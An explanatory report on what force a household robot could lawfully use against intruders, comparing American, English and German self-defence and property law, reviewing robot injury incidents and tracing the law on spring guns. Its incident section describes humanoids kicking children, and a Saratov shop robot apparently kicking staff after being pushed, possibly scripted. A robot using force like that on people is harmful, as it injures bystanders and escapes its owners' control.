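# What force a household robot may lawfully use to protect people and property

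## How much force may a person use to defend people and property?

A household robot is a mobile machine that works in a home and can touch or move people and things, whether it decides for itself or a person steers it. Suppose one is alone in a house at night when its microphones pick up a breaking window. It could turn on the lights, call the police, speak to the intruder, block the hallway, grab the intruder's arm or hit them. Which of these would be lawful depends first on law that courts and legislatures made for human beings, because arguments about what a robot may do to an intruder start from what a person could lawfully have done in its place.

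People may generally use force to stop an attack on themselves or someone else, and may even kill if nothing less would prevent death or serious injury. They may also use force to protect belongings, but much less of it. The United States, England and Germany set different, sometimes very different, conditions for using force.

### Force, deadly force and justification

New Jersey Courts' *Justification* (1988), a model instruction for judges to give to juries, describes non-deadly force as any violence, compulsion or constraint on a person that does not threaten death or serious injury. Force therefore includes gripping someone's wrist or pinning them against a wall, as well as hitting them. Deadly force is force that the user means to cause death or serious bodily injury, or knows will create a substantial risk of it. Serious bodily injury (called "serious bodily harm" or "great bodily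 harm" in some statutes) is an injury that risks death, or causes lasting disfigurement or long loss of the use of a body part or organ. Under the New Jersey instruction, firing at a person, or at a spot where the shooter believes someone to be, is deadly force. Pointing a gun to frighten someone is not deadly force if the person holding it does not actually mean to use it.

Unarmed force can also cause serious harm. In an English case reported by the Law Gazette, a householder restrained an intruder partly with a headlock, and the man suffered an injury with little prospect of recovery. The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission's *First Draft of Report #66* (2020), a proposal for a new criminal code in Washington, would have counted force as deadly whenever it was more likely than not to kill or seriously injure. Its commentary lists factors that can make force deadly, including its duration,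 the part of the body it is applied to and the health of the person it is used on. Under that definition, a long hold on the neck may count as deadly force when a brief one does not, regardless of intent.

Hitting or holding someone against their will is normally both a crime and a civil wrong, or tort. A justification is a legal ground that makes otherwise unlawful force lawful; in tort law it is usually called a privilege. Criminal and civil cases run separately. In a criminal case the state prosecutes, and in England and most of the United States, once there is some evidence of self-defence, the prosecutor must disprove it beyond reasonable doubt. In a civil case the injured person sues for money, and the standard of proof is lower.

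The same incident can lead to both a criminal prosecution and a civil claim. Hodge Jones & Allen's *What constitutes an unreasonable, but not “grossly disproportionate” use of force?* recounts the case of Tony Martin, a Norfolk farmer who killed a 16-year-old, Fred Barras, during an attempted burglary at Martin's home. A jury convicted Martin of murder, which an appeal court reduced to manslaughter. Barras's accomplice, whom Martin had wounded, went to prison for his part in the burglary and brought a claim for damages. In Florida, the chapter in the Florida Senate's *Justifiable Use of Force* (2013) provides immunity from both criminal prosecution and civil action for justifiable force.

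### The tests for defending a person

Funk (2023), a former federal prosecutor who compared American, English and German law, writes that the American defence requires the defender to believe, honestly and reasonably, that an unlawful attack is happening or imminent and that this much force is necessary to stop it. Deadly force may be used only to prevent certain kinds of harm.

Self-defence requires an unlawful attack. Nobody may fight off lawful force, so a prisoner cannot claim self-defence against the guard who locks the cell. Someone who starts a fight generally loses the defence as well, though American courts restore it if that person withdraws or the other side escalates without justification. Hefendehl's (2024) lecture notes on section 32 of the German criminal code, *Die Notwehr (Teil 1)*, define an attack as human conduct that threatens an individual's legally protected interests.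 That excludes a stray dog and a person whose arm strikes someone during an epileptic seizure. Different and narrower rules govern the response to those. In the house with the broken window, the glass alone does not establish an attack, because the figure on the sill could be a burglar, a firefighter or a teenager who forgot the key.

Imminence means that the threat is happening or about to happen, so a person need not wait to be hit before using force. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England, *Self-Defence and the Prevention of Crime*, cites old authority for the right to strike first. In Germany an attack is present once the attacker's conduct is about to turn directly into injury, and it remains present as long as there is a threat of repetition. Hefendehl describes a case in which two men, one with a box cutter and the other with a screwdriver, kicked at a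 man's front door and shouted for him to come out. He fetched a kitchen knife, opened the door and stabbed them both while the blade of the box cutter was still retracted. A lower court found no present attack, but the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest criminal court, held that view too narrow. By contrast, there was no present attack when a woman shot her sleeping husband after years of beatings, no matter how certain the next beating was.

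The D.C. Criminal Code Reform Commission proposed loosening this test by dropping the requirement of an immediate threat. Force would only have to be necessary "in its timing, nature, and degree", which could cover a harm that is distant but otherwise inevitable. The Commission borrowed an example from the commentary to the Model Penal Code, a template statute on which 29 states partly based their criminal codes. In the example, a man on a month's stay in the mountains learns that his companion plans to kill him near the end of it, and he may take the companion's car to escape. The example is persuasive because taking a car is so mild, so it offers little support for using violence early.

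Necessity requires that no milder means would have stopped the threat, and German courts can apply this strictly. Wagner's *Nothilfe gegen einen Erpresser und ihre Grenzen* analyses a 2021 judgment about a man whose friend was being blackmailed with a compromising photograph. The man asked to borrow the blackmailer's phone and ran off with it, meaning to delete the picture and return the phone. When the blackmailer caught up and demanded it back, the man hit him. The Federal Court of Justice upheld the man's conviction. It held that the blackmail was a continuing attack and that he was entitled to help his friend, but that he should first have explained that he knew about the photograph and only wanted to delete it, which might have made the blow unnecessary. The ruling is open to argument, and Wagner notes that even the federal prosecutor found the reasoning unconvincing.

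Under the same judgment, a defender need not risk their safety on a mild measure that may fail, but must try it first if a failure would still leave enough time for a measure that is certain to work. German courts apply the same idea to weapons. A defender must normally threaten to use the weapon first, then shoot at the legs, and shoot to kill only as a last resort, but may skip steps when the danger doesn't allow for them. A defender must also seek help from the police first if officers can arrive in time.

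Courts judge the defensive act as of the moment it was carried out, and its outcome matters less than one might expect. In a German teaching case adapted from a real one, a man struck an attacker with the butt of a pistol, and the gun went off and killed the attacker. Because the blow was necessary, self-defence also covered the death. English prosecutors follow a similar principle, that reasonable force can cause a terrible injury and unreasonable force can, by luck, cause only a trivial one.

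Proportionality requires that the harm done be in keeping with the harm threatened. American law permits deadly force only against a threat of death or serious bodily injury or, in most states, to stop certain dangerous felonies. Funk's examples of these felonies are kidnapping, arson, rape, burglary and robbery. Burglary blurs the line between protecting people and protecting property, since a burglar may intend only to steal. When the force is not deadly, the amount allowed rises with the harm threatened. According to the D.C. commission's commentary, a beating about the head may warrant a great deal of force in reply, but a grazing of the arm does not.

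The three systems treat a defender's mistaken beliefs differently. In most American states the belief must be reasonable, which New Jersey Courts' *Defense of Property* (2003) explains as what a person of ordinary prudence and intelligence would believe in the same situation. A reasonable belief can protect the defender even if it turns out to be wrong. Germany judges the situation as a sensible observer would have seen it at the moment of defence. England is more forgiving, because section 76 of the *Criminal Justice and Immigration Act 2008* lets defendants rely on a belief they genuinely held, even if it was an unreasonable mistake, unless the mistake came from voluntary intoxication.

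Under the English rule, the jury takes the facts as the defender honestly believed them to be, then decides whether a reasonable person would regard the force as reasonable or excessive on those facts. If a man honestly mistakes a torch for a gun, the jury may treat him as if he had faced a gun, but it still decides how much force a gun would have justified. Funk therefore overstates the rule in presenting it as a complete rejection of objective standards.

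The Act also allows for the effects of fear and surprise on human judgement. A person under attack may not be able to "weigh to a nicety" exactly what is needed, and evidence that they did only what they honestly and instinctively thought necessary counts strongly in their favour. The quoted phrase comes from a 1971 judgment, *Palmer*, which also contains the words "a moment of unexpected anguish".

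The tests are largely the same for defending another person. English law treats defence of another as self-defence, and Hawaii and New Jersey have provisions for it that parallel those for self-defence. Courts in Washington, D.C., judge the force by what the helper could reasonably perceive, which may be less than the victim knew. German law also requires at least the victim's presumed consent to the help.

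### Retreat and the home

About one-fourth of American states, by Funk's count, require defenders who can retreat in complete safety to do so before using deadly force, because force seems unnecessary when a person can simply walk away. The other states impose no general duty to retreat, and people usually call their statutes stand-your-ground laws. These laws remove the duty to retreat but do not make deadly force lawful against a minor threat, although people often assume in public debate that they do.

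Even the states that require retreat make an exception for the home, known as the castle doctrine. The Rockefeller Institute's *Stand-Your-Ground, the Castle Doctrine, and Public Safety* traces it to the Middle Ages. *Castle Doctrine* reprints its best-known American statement, written in 1914 by the New York judge Benjamin Cardozo. He reasoned that a man attacked in his own dwelling need not become "a fugitive from his own home", because people flee to reach shelter and the home is that shelter.

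The exception is less settled when attacker and victim live together. The Washington, D.C., appeals court has never squarely adopted the castle doctrine, and it has refused to apply it between people who share a home, reasoning that they owe each other some effort to calm things down. In general, the court imposes no duty to retreat, but it lets a jury treat a failure to step back as evidence about whether the danger was real. The court explained that it imposes no such duty because the average person facing death cannot calmly work out whether it is safe to flee.

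The result is similar in England, where by statute a person has no duty to retreat, but the chance to do so is a factor in deciding whether force was reasonable. German law goes further and does not count flight as a milder alternative to force, on the traditional principle that right need not yield to wrong.

### The weaker permission to protect property

Hawaii's statute is a convenient example because it follows the Model Penal Code but drops some of its complications. The Hawaii State Legislature's *Use of force for the protection of property* sets out the rules in section 703-306, with an official commentary.

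Subsection (1) permits a person to use force they believe is immediately necessary to prevent trespass, burglary or unlawful entry on land or in a building, or to prevent theft, criminal damage or another wrongful taking of movable property. The property must be in their possession or that of someone they are acting to protect. If the intruder also puts someone in fear of injury, as a robber may, the separate and broader rules on defending people apply instead.

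Before using force, the defender must ask the other person to stop, a requirement in subsection (2) that does not apply to self-defence. The defender may skip the request only if they believe it would be useless, would put someone in danger, or would take so long that the property would suffer substantial harm in the meantime. The commentary bases this requirement on "the high value to be placed upon prevention of human suffering".

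Subsection (3) deals with deadly force, which the commentary describes as "ordinarily not permitted". One exception applies when someone with no claim of right to a dwelling tries to throw the occupants out. The commentary attributes this exception to the common law's traditional regard for the home. The other covers burglary, robbery, and felony theft or property damage, but only if the criminal has used or threatened deadly force, or if milder resistance would expose the defender or another person present to substantial danger of serious bodily injury. According to the commentary, self-defence would cover both of those situations anyway. Apart from the dwelling exception, then, Hawaii in effect permits deadly force in defence of property only to protect people. A separate and stricter clause governs devices that fire by themselves, such as spring guns.

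States vary, and New Jersey's version allows no deadly force to protect movable belongings unless another ground, such as self-defence, justifies it. It also bars a person from using force to remove a trespasser while knowing that this will expose the trespasser to substantial danger of serious bodily injury, as turning a drunk man out into a blizzard might.

Outside Texas, people in the United States who could save their property only by killing must usually let it go and sue. A court explained in 1929 that money can make up for lost property but not for a lost life. Funk quotes the Texas statute, which narrowly permits deadly force against someone fleeing with property immediately after a burglary, a robbery or a theft at night, if there is no other safe way to recover the goods.

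### Break-ins in three legal systems

When someone forces their way into a home at night, the rules on defending people and the rules on defending property both apply, and legislatures have strengthened the householder's legal position in different ways.

Several American states make it easier to justify force in a home by presuming that the defender reasonably believed there was danger. The Florida Senate's *Home protection; use or threatened use of deadly force* presumes that a person who uses deadly force against someone breaking into a dwelling reasonably feared death or great bodily harm to themselves or another. The break-in is enough to raise the presumption, so the defender need not show that the intruder had a knife or made a threat. New Jersey has a more limited presumption that a defender inside a dwelling reasonably believed they were in substantial danger of bodily harm, unless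 the state disproves it beyond reasonable doubt. Both presumptions concern danger to people, so they seem not to apply in an empty house, where only the weaker permission to protect property remains.

England instead changed the test for how much force is reasonable. In ordinary cases, disproportionate force is never reasonable. Since 2013, in what section 76 calls a householder case, only *grossly* disproportionate force is automatically unreasonable. The courts have rejected newspapers' reading that householders may use any force short of that. After prosecutors declined to charge the householder who had used the headlock, the injured man challenged the law in the High Court. It ruled in 2016 that juries must decide whether the force was grossly disproportionate and, if it was not, whether it was still reasonable in the circumstances as the householder believed them to be. Force can therefore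 be unreasonable without being grossly disproportionate. The Court of Appeal confirmed this a year later and suggested that juries consider factors such as the shock of meeting an intruder, the time of day and the presence of children.

The householder rule applies only if the defender is in or partly in a dwelling, is not trespassing there, believes that the other person is, and is acting to protect people. The ordinary standard applies in the garden, and disproportionate force to protect property is unlawful even indoors. Someone watching the break-in on a phone from another city is not covered, because they are not in the building. The rule can give considerable protection to those it does cover. IBTimes UK's *Derbyshire Farmer Who Shot Two Teens on His Property Won't Face CPS Charges* (2026) reports that prosecutors decided in July 2026 not to charge Robert Lomas, who had shot two teenagers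 on his property during an alleged burglary in 2024, killing one of them. The prosecutors concluded that he had acted within the householder provisions.

Germany has little need for a special rule on burglars, and has none, because section 32 of its Criminal Code justifies whatever defence is necessary against a present unlawful attack on any individual interest, including property. The defender must choose the mildest means that will reliably work, but need not weigh the harm to the attacker against the value of what they are protecting. In 1935 a German court was prepared to accept deadly force in defence of a few pennies.

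Later courts and scholars have added limits to the text, and today a gross mismatch can defeat the defence. Funk reports a rule of thumb that deadly force may be lawful to protect property worth more than 100 euros. That figure is too simple, because the values at stake matter only to a limited extent and case by case. Hefendehl discusses a dispute over a parking space where a Bavarian court expected the driver to look for another one. If there is none, the driver must first ask the person standing in the space to leave. Carrying that person out of the way might be lawful, but injuring them would not be.

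Bommer (2023), in *Das deutsche Notwehrrecht*, explains that the Swiss provision is as short as the German one but requires a defence "appropriate to the circumstances", so Swiss courts do not accept killing or seriously injuring someone to save property. A reform draft that Bommer reviews would bring German law much closer to this. Funk's broader claim that American law protects attackers better than its reputation suggests holds up well on property, where German law is plainly harsher on attackers. The claim is weaker when American law is compared with English law, because English juries still judge the amount of force by an objective standard.

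### A stolen bicycle

Which of these rules applies can change within seconds. Suppose a woman finds a stranger in her garage holding her bicycle. He has threatened nobody, so she may use only the force allowed to protect property. Under Hawaii's rule, she must first tell him to leave the bicycle alone, unless she believes that would be pointless, dangerous or too late. If he ignores her, she may pull the bicycle away or shove him back, but she may not swing a spade at his head.

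If he gets past her and runs down the street, pushing the bicycle, she may still try to recover it. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Householders and the use of force against intruders* (2013), a statement for the public issued jointly with the police, says that a person chasing a fleeing intruder is no longer acting in self-defence, but that a rugby tackle or a single blow would probably be reasonable. In Germany the theft counts as a present attack until the thief has secured the stolen property, so section 32 still applies and she must use the mildest effective means.

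He stops two steps ahead of her, turns and raises a knife. The bicycle is no longer legally relevant, because she now faces an imminent threat of death. She may use deadly force if nothing less will stop the threat. But she has left her home, which changes the rules in some places. In the minority of American states with a duty to retreat, she must back away if she can do so in complete safety. In England, she no longer has the extra leeway given to householders, so her force must be proportionate. A German court would not expect her to run, but it would normally expect her to give a warning before using a deadly weapon, if there was time.

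Then he drops the knife and rides off. The threat to her life is over, so the law no longer permits deadly force, even though he still has her bicycle. A blow that would have been lawful a moment earlier could now be a crime. Funk sees this problem in a shooting at a Houston taqueria in January 2023, where a customer fired repeatedly at a masked robber. Funk considers the first shots unquestionably justified but thinks the last ones may not have been.

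## What have household and security robots done to people so far?

In October 2026 the Chinese company Unitree released a video of a humanoid robot that it presents as a bodyguard. *Unitree Unveils Fearsome Bodyguard Robot* (Landymore, 2026) describes a staged scene from the video in which the robot scares off a man with a knife. Most of the injuries that robots have actually caused were accidents, and in several of those a person was steering the machine.

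Few of these accidents happened in homes. Some involved security robots, meaning mobile machines whose main job is to watch, deter or respond to intruders. Most involved humanoids performing in museums, parks and shopping malls. These accidents are still relevant to household robots because anyone with the money can now order some of the same models.

### Collisions and falls

The best-known accident with a security robot happened in July 2016 at the Stanford Shopping Center in Palo Alto, California. A Knightscope K5, a wheeled patrol robot that weighs about 300 pounds (136 kg), collided with a 16-month-old boy, leaving him with a scrape and a swollen foot. The AI Incident Database titles the case "Security Robot Rolls Over Child in Mall" (linked from *Incident 1536*, an entry about a later accident). The boy's parents said the robot knocked him down and kept going over his foot. Knightscope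 said the robot swerved to avoid him and stopped when he ran backwards into it. In both accounts, the robot was driving itself and the contact was unintended. A year later, another K5 rolled into a fountain at an office complex in Washington, D.C., and hurt nobody.

Humanoid robots can also hit people with their limbs. In March 2026 one was dancing in a shopping mall in the Chinese province of Shaanxi when its arm hit a child in the face. According to the OECD's *Humanoid Robot Injures Child During Dance Performance in Shaanxi* (2026), the robot failed to detect the child and carried on dancing. This account is an AI-generated summary from the incident monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and it attributes the injury to an "AI malfunction". But if the robot was playing back a dance without checking for people nearby, it could have hit the child while working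 as designed.

Humanoids also fall over. The Online Citizen's *Humanoid robot kicks child during public performance in Xinjiang* (2026) mentions an earlier injury case in China, in which a Unitree G1 reportedly lost its balance in front of a crowd. The G1, one of Unitree's smaller humanoids, weighs roughly 70 pounds (32 kg), and its joints can produce more than 100 newton metres of torque, according to figures quoted in Prada's *Humanoid Robot Kicks Small Child in the Stomach During Public Demonstration* (2026). That is about the twisting force of a 10 kg weight hanging from the end of a one-metre bar.

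### Accidents with a person at the controls

The worst documented injury in the humanoid cases happened on 12 November 2025 in Xiangyang, Hubei, China, where a kindergarten class visiting the city's science museum stood in a circle around a Unitree robot. The fullest account, 紫牛新闻's *5岁女童科技馆看表演遭机器人踢中面部，四颗牙齿脱落* (2026), draws on the mother of a five-year-old girl, who has watched the museum's camera recordings. A staff member was controlling the robot when it approached the children, took two steps forward and swung its leg, kicking the girl in the upper lip. She lost two milk teeth from the blow and two more during treatment, and doctors stitched her lip. After five laser treatments she still has a visible scar, which her mother expects to fade but not disappear. A permanent facial scar may well count as lasting disfigurement, which would make it a serious bodily injury in American law.

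The museum said that the operator had misjudged the safe distance and mishandled the robot during what was meant to be a rehearsal. This is plausible, but it also shifts blame from the museum to another company, which employed the operator. The family repeatedly asked for his training records and the robot's operating log, but nobody had produced them more than nine months after the accident. The two sides then settled, and the museum still puts on shows with Unitree robots, according to 羊城晚报's *宇树机器人踢掉女孩牙齿，涉事方回应* (2026).

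The OECD's *Child Injured by Humanoid Robot During Demonstration in China* (2026) attributes the harm in the same accident to the robot's "autonomous or semi-autonomous behavior", but nothing in the museum's or the mother's account supports that description. Anyone who used such summaries to count injuries caused by autonomous robots would probably include this one by mistake.

A robot kicked a second child on 1 June 2026, at an amusement park in the botanical garden of Urumqi, in Xinjiang. The humanoid, probably a G1, was wearing a clown wig and performing martial arts close to a group of children, with no clear barrier between them. A spinning kick hit a boy in the abdomen and he doubled over in pain, but his mother said he was not seriously hurt. One widely shared post said the robot had gone "rogue". *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026), from the Russian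 state broadcaster RT en Español, reports that the parents complained that staff had been steering it. The AI Incident Database treats the exact cause as not established, which is fair, since a person can start a stored kick with one button without controlling where the foot lands.

That way of working seems to be common at such shows. In 中国新闻周刊's *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026), an amusement park manager says that people with no experience learn very quickly to run a humanoid by remote control. The manager's park trains its operators, assigns a second person to safety and clears the area before any large movement. But the industry has no common standard, and operators elsewhere may use only a strip of tape to keep people back, or nothing. These precautions work by keeping people at a distance, which is hardly possible in a hallway or a kitchen.

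In December 2025, a Unitree G1 humanoid robot in China kicked an engineer, causing him pain. The robot was being teleoperated (controlled by a person at a distance) and was copying that person's movements. The OECD's *Unitree G1 Humanoid Robot Accidentally Kicks Engineer During AI Motion Test* (2025) presents the incident as a warning about malfunctioning AI, although the robot was meant to repeat whatever the person did.

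An older case shows how easily an operator's steering mistake can be taken for a robot acting on its own. In November 2016, at a technology fair in Shenzhen, a three-foot robot for teaching children English smashed a glass booth, and the broken glass cut a visitor's ankle. A news report in the AI Incident Database describes the robot as having suddenly gone out of control, but the fair's organisers blamed an operator who had pressed forward instead of reverse.

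### Faults and unexplained movements

Evidence of software faults is weaker than headlines suggest. A whistleblower at the American firm Figure AI warned that its humanoids were strong enough to crush a human skull. Landymore reports the whistleblower's claim that one of them suddenly malfunctioned and punched a refrigerator, leaving a deep gash in the stainless steel door and narrowly missing an employee. If the account is accurate, this is the clearest example here of a dangerous movement that nobody commanded, but it is one person's allegation and the robot touched nobody.

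In September 2026, reports spread that a humanoid robot in China had "attacked" its engineer. The headline of Organiser's *Humanoid robot's attack-like moves spark safety concerns in China* (2026) describes the robot attacking him with kung fu kicks, but according to the summary beneath it, the robot made sudden movements during a test and "appeared to kick" the engineer and knock his remote control away. The remote suggests that a person had at least some control over the robot until then. The kicks could have come from a wrong command, a stored routine, a loss of balance or a software fault, and the cause cannot be determined from a video without the robot's logs. There is no evidence that the robot had the purpose implied by the word "attack".

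### The shop robot that "fought back"

One incident does look like self-defence. At the end of August 2026, a customer in an electronics shop in the Russian city of Saratov offered his hand to a humanoid that greeted visitors, got no response and pushed it lightly, according to Novinky's *Zákazník v ruském obchodě strčil do humanoida, ten zaútočil* (2026). The robot, apparently a G1, recoiled, started playing fighting music and took up a wide stance. As two shop assistants tried to hold it, it threw high kicks, one of which seems to have hit an assistant in the groin. After about twenty seconds it stopped and raised its arms. The customer was frightened but unhurt.

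*Humanoid Robot Fights Back After Getting Shoved* (Tangermann, 2026) points out that the robot may have been under remote control or following a set sequence of actions, and that the whole scene may have been scripted. There is some reason to suspect a stunt, since the shop itself published the recording (Monitor, *Robot v ruski trgovini napadel stranko*, 2026), and *Робот устроил драку с людьми в российском магазине* (Jin, 2026) remarks on how calm the woman behind the counter stayed. Neither fact proves staging, because a shop might publish a real mishap for the attention and the woman might have seen the routine before.

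The music is perhaps the best clue, because it fits a stored performance much better than a response to danger, whether the push or a person set the performance off. Even if the robot had been built to hit back, its owner would have little legal protection. A light push at a machine threatens property at most, and a high kick at the customer's body would be hard to justify as necessary to protect that property.

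### Unitree's bodyguard

Unitree introduced the H2-X "Kung Fu Legend Guardian" in a video on 21 October 2026 and says it can "serve and guard" its owner. The robot builds on the H2, a humanoid about 1.8 metres tall that weighs about 70 kg with its battery. According to Free Press Journal's *'Please Use The Robot Safely & In A Friendly Manner'* (2026), Unitree has not confirmed whether the H2-X keeps those specifications.

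Much of the video shows the robot doing acrobatics, such as flipping over cars and leaping from a four-metre platform. It also punches a dent in a car door, fights off an intruder armed with a stick, and confronts the man with the knife, whom it disarms, according to Free Press Journal. A punch that dents a car door could cause serious bodily injury if it hit someone's head, so at least some of what Unitree is advertising would be deadly force if the robot's owner used it on a person.

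The rescues are no more reassuring. In one scene the robot raises the front of a car off a trapped dummy. In another it dives in front of a slowly moving car to save a child, also a dummy, and the impact sends the dummy flying onto the pavement. Landymore thinks a real child would have suffered brain damage. That is a guess from a video, but the scene shows how a protective act can do more harm than the danger it was meant to prevent. Since the car was moving slowly, the robot might well have had a milder way to help.

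Unitree has not said whether the robot in the video acted by itself, followed stored movements or had a person steering it. It also has not explained how an H2-X would recognise an attack or whether the robot would step in without an order. The intended use is vague too. Global Times' *Unitree unveils H2-X ‘Kung Fu Legend Guardian’* (2026) describes the scenes as possible applications in security and rescue, while TechRadar's *Unitree reveals its H2-X bodyguard robot* calls a general sale unlikely. Unitree has announced no price or sales plan, and the eight-hour battery life it advertises is for standing still.

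The company asked people to use the robot "safely and in a friendly manner", and it reportedly advises onlookers to stay two to three metres away. Keeping that distance is sensible after the accidents in Xiangyang and Urumqi, but it is hard to reconcile with the robot's advertised job as a bodyguard, which requires it to work within arm's reach of an attacker and usually of the person it protects.

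### What home humanoids can do

Humanoids are already on sale to private customers. In May 2026 Unitree opened its first directly operated shop in China, on a shopping street in Beijing, where visitors can try the G1 and place orders, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Say Hi to Robot Buddies!* (2026). Unitree's standard H2 has a list price of $29,900. These machines can run, dance and kick, but Tangermann wrote in September 2026 that humanoids still seemed years away from cleaning a messy flat or doing the dishes.

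Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot from 1X, is meant for the home. The magazine Complex says it performs basic tasks such as taking out the rubbish and watering plants. When 1X opened orders in October 2025, it planned to have its employees steer the robot remotely through chores it had not yet learned, at times the owner had agreed to. Someone who meets a Neo in a hallway may therefore be unable to tell whether it is controlled by software or by a stranger wearing a headset in another building.

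The share of a robot's work that people do by teleoperation probably varies widely between models and will change as the software improves. Unitree's founder, Wang Xingxing, said in October 2026 that a breakthrough in robots' ability to understand and carry out real-world tasks was most likely within one to three years. Wang has a commercial interest in optimism, but even if progress is slower, today's limits would be a poor guide to what a household robot bought now will be able to do after a few software updates.

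### Has a robot ever defended anyone?

None of these incidents shows a robot deciding on its own to use force because it judged a person or property to be under threat. The Saratov incident could be read that way, but other explanations are likelier, and the attacks in Unitree's video were staged. Police in Dallas killed a gunman with a robot in 2016, but officers steered it and set off the bomb it carried. These incidents don't prove that no robot has ever defended anyone. They also give little reason to expect restraint from robots that guard people or property, because most of the robots that hurt people were there to entertain.

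These incidents also can't show how dangerous the robots are, because calculating an injury rate requires knowing how many hours people spent near them. The closest figure available is a loose count of machines, from Wang's statement that Unitree has made roughly 10,000 to 20,000 G1s since May 2024. For the same number of injuries, the hourly rate would be 56 times as high if each robot ran for one hour a week as it would be if each ran for eight hours a day. The risk also depends on what the robots are doing. A robot doing spinning kicks in a ring of children is much more likely to hurt someone than one folding towels, so the show accidents may overstate the danger from ordinary housework.

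Other gaps in the record make the danger look smaller than it is. The robot in Xiangyang kicked the girl in front of her kindergarten class, and she eventually lost four teeth because of the injury. Her case drew wide attention only in August 2026, after her family and the companies had failed for months to agree on compensation. If an injury that serious can stay out of the news for so long, bruises and near misses must often go unrecorded. Nearly all the known cases also happened in public, where bystanders or security cameras were filming. In a private home, the injured person may be the only witness, and the robot may have the only recording.

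## Why may no one guard property with a deadly trap?

None of those robots hurt anyone to protect a building, but simpler machines have. The best known is the spring gun, a gun rigged to fire when someone opens a door or touches a wire. English and American courts have ruled on spring guns for two centuries. Meyerowitz (2019), in *Landmarks*, used one of those rulings to ask what a security robot may do to a thief.

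Most of the rulings went against the person who set the gun, though the first important one did not. Courts and legislatures have since limited deadly traps in two ways, and which one applies can determine whether a trap's owner has committed a crime.

### From the nut gatherer to the tulip beds

Poverty and hunger followed the Napoleonic Wars in England, and many people trespassed to find food. Landowners responded by setting spring guns and man-traps, most commonly steel jaws that closed on a leg, according to the history in the Court of Appeal's *R v Cockburn* (2008).

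In *Ilott v Wilkes* (1820), a man went to gather nuts in a wood where he knew there were spring guns. He stepped on a wire and a gun shot him. The King's Bench, one of the senior English courts, unanimously rejected his claim for damages. The judges accepted that the owner could not lawfully have used a dangerous weapon on him in person. But Justice Holroyd reasoned that a man who knows about the guns and enters anyway fires the gun himself, so the shot was not the owner's act. Justice Best added that an absent owner cannot match his force to a trespasser's resistance and has to rely on terror. He also feared that gentlemen who could not preserve their game would leave the countryside.

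In *Johnson v. Patterson* (1840), the Supreme Court of Connecticut rejected Holroyd's reasoning. A man had warned his neighbour and then scattered poison to kill the neighbour's trespassing fowls. The court imagined an owner who announces that he will stand in his hundred-acre field at a certain hour and shoot anyone who enters. A trespasser who goes in knows the danger and hopes to escape it, just as the nut gatherer did, yet the owner is plainly the one who shoots him. The court added that if knowing the risk amounted to consent, a state could justly execute people for every offence, since offenders choose to break laws they know. These objections defeat most of Holroyd's argument. A warning may keep some people away, but it does not justify shooting those who enter anyway.

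In June 1825 Charles Tennyson asked the House of Commons to ban spring guns. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, he had found hardly a single case in which one had hit a poacher. Sir Francis Burdett, another member, said the usual victims were children picking up sticks or flowers and travellers who had lost their way. Tennyson thought warning boards were useless at night, and useless to people who could not read or who crossed the fence between two boards.

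He also asked his opponents to imagine a machine that could pick out the mischievous trespasser and spare everyone else. He argued that an owner who left such a machine on watch would be as guilty as one who killed the trespasser by hand, because nobody may kill to stop a trespass. He thought real spring guns made the crime worse because they fire at anyone who sets them off.

Stuart Wortley, who used the guns on his own land, replied that they prevented bloodshed because poachers who feared them stayed away and did not fight gamekeepers. His own example weakens this argument, because the poachers he scared off went to a neighbouring estate and fought the gamekeepers there, and men on both sides were wounded.

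The Commons voted 35 to 27 to take the bill forward, but a ban did not become law until 1827. In that year's House of Lords debate, recorded in Hansard's *spring guns bill*, an opponent argued that the guns were meant to deter theft, and that hitting an innocent man did this as completely as hitting a guilty one. This may be true of deterrence, which is a good reason not to decide the question on deterrence alone.

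The Act exempted only spring guns set in a dwelling house between sunset and sunrise. Hansard records that one member objected in 1826 that a householder would be liable if a spring gun in his house shot a burglar. The Lords responded with an amendment. Hansard also records an unsuccessful attempt to extend it to gardens, hothouses and conservatories behind seven-foot walls.

A year later the Court of Common Pleas decided *Bird v Holbrook* (1828), in which an owner had set a spring gun without warning. Thieves had taken flowers and roots worth £20 from his walled garden, and he had run the gun's wires across the paths and to the tulip beds. The gun shot a young man who had come in to fetch a stray peafowl, and the young man won his claim. Justice Burrough observed that the owner, had he been present, would have had no right even to detain him, and that "no man can do indirectly that which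 he is forbidden to do directly".

### The English offence today

Section 31 of the *Offences against the Person Act 1861* re-enacted the ban and is still in force. It covers any spring gun, man-trap or "other engine" calculated to kill or inflict grievous bodily harm, if the person who sets it intends it to do so to a trespasser or anyone else who touches it. Anyone who takes over a property and knowingly leaves such a trap in place is also guilty. Traps for vermin are exempt.

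The exception for houses at night is also still in force, but it provides only that nothing "in this section" makes such a trap unlawful. A householder whose trap killed someone would therefore seem to need a separate defence to a charge of murder or manslaughter.

Prosecutors rarely use the section, but they used it against Nigel Cockburn, who had hung a steel object studded with about 20 four-inch nails in his shed. It swung down when anyone opened the door. In July 2006 an army officer on a lawful investigation pushed the door open with one arm across his face, and a nail went into his forearm. Cockburn's lawyer argued that the object was not an engine because only gravity moved it. In a 1964 case, a man who had wired a French window to give his wife a severe shock had escaped conviction because the wires were electrical, not mechanical. The Court of Appeal still upheld Cockburn's conviction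 and told judges to look pragmatically at the object and at what sets it off. Under that approach, it would be hard to argue that a motor-driven arm is not an engine.

The jury had acquitted Cockburn of wounding with intent to do grievous bodily harm. Section 31 required the prosecution to prove only that he recognised the risk of death or such harm. An owner who hopes nobody will touch the trap can therefore still be guilty.

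### The shotgun in the farmhouse

The best-known American case is *Katko v. Briney*, decided by the Supreme Court of Iowa in 1971. According to the opinion, Bertha Briney inherited a farmhouse in 1957, and nobody lived in it afterwards. Over the next ten years, intruders broke its windows and took household goods. She and her husband, Edward, boarded it up and posted signs against trespassing, and he testified that he had complained many times to the sheriffs of two counties.

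On 11 June 1967, three days after another break-in, the Brineys fastened a 20-gauge shotgun to an iron bed and ran a wire from the bedroom doorknob to the trigger. Edward first aimed the gun at stomach height, then lowered it to the legs at Bertha's suggestion. They posted no warning about it, and he admitted that he had wanted nobody to know it was there.

Marvin Katko thought the house was abandoned. He and a friend had already taken old bottles and fruit jars from it, and on the evening of 16 July they returned for more. They pulled a board off a porch window and climbed in. When Katko opened the bedroom door, the shot blew away much of his lower right leg, including part of the shinbone. He spent 40 days in hospital, about a year in a cast and another year in a brace. The leg remained deformed and shorter than the other.

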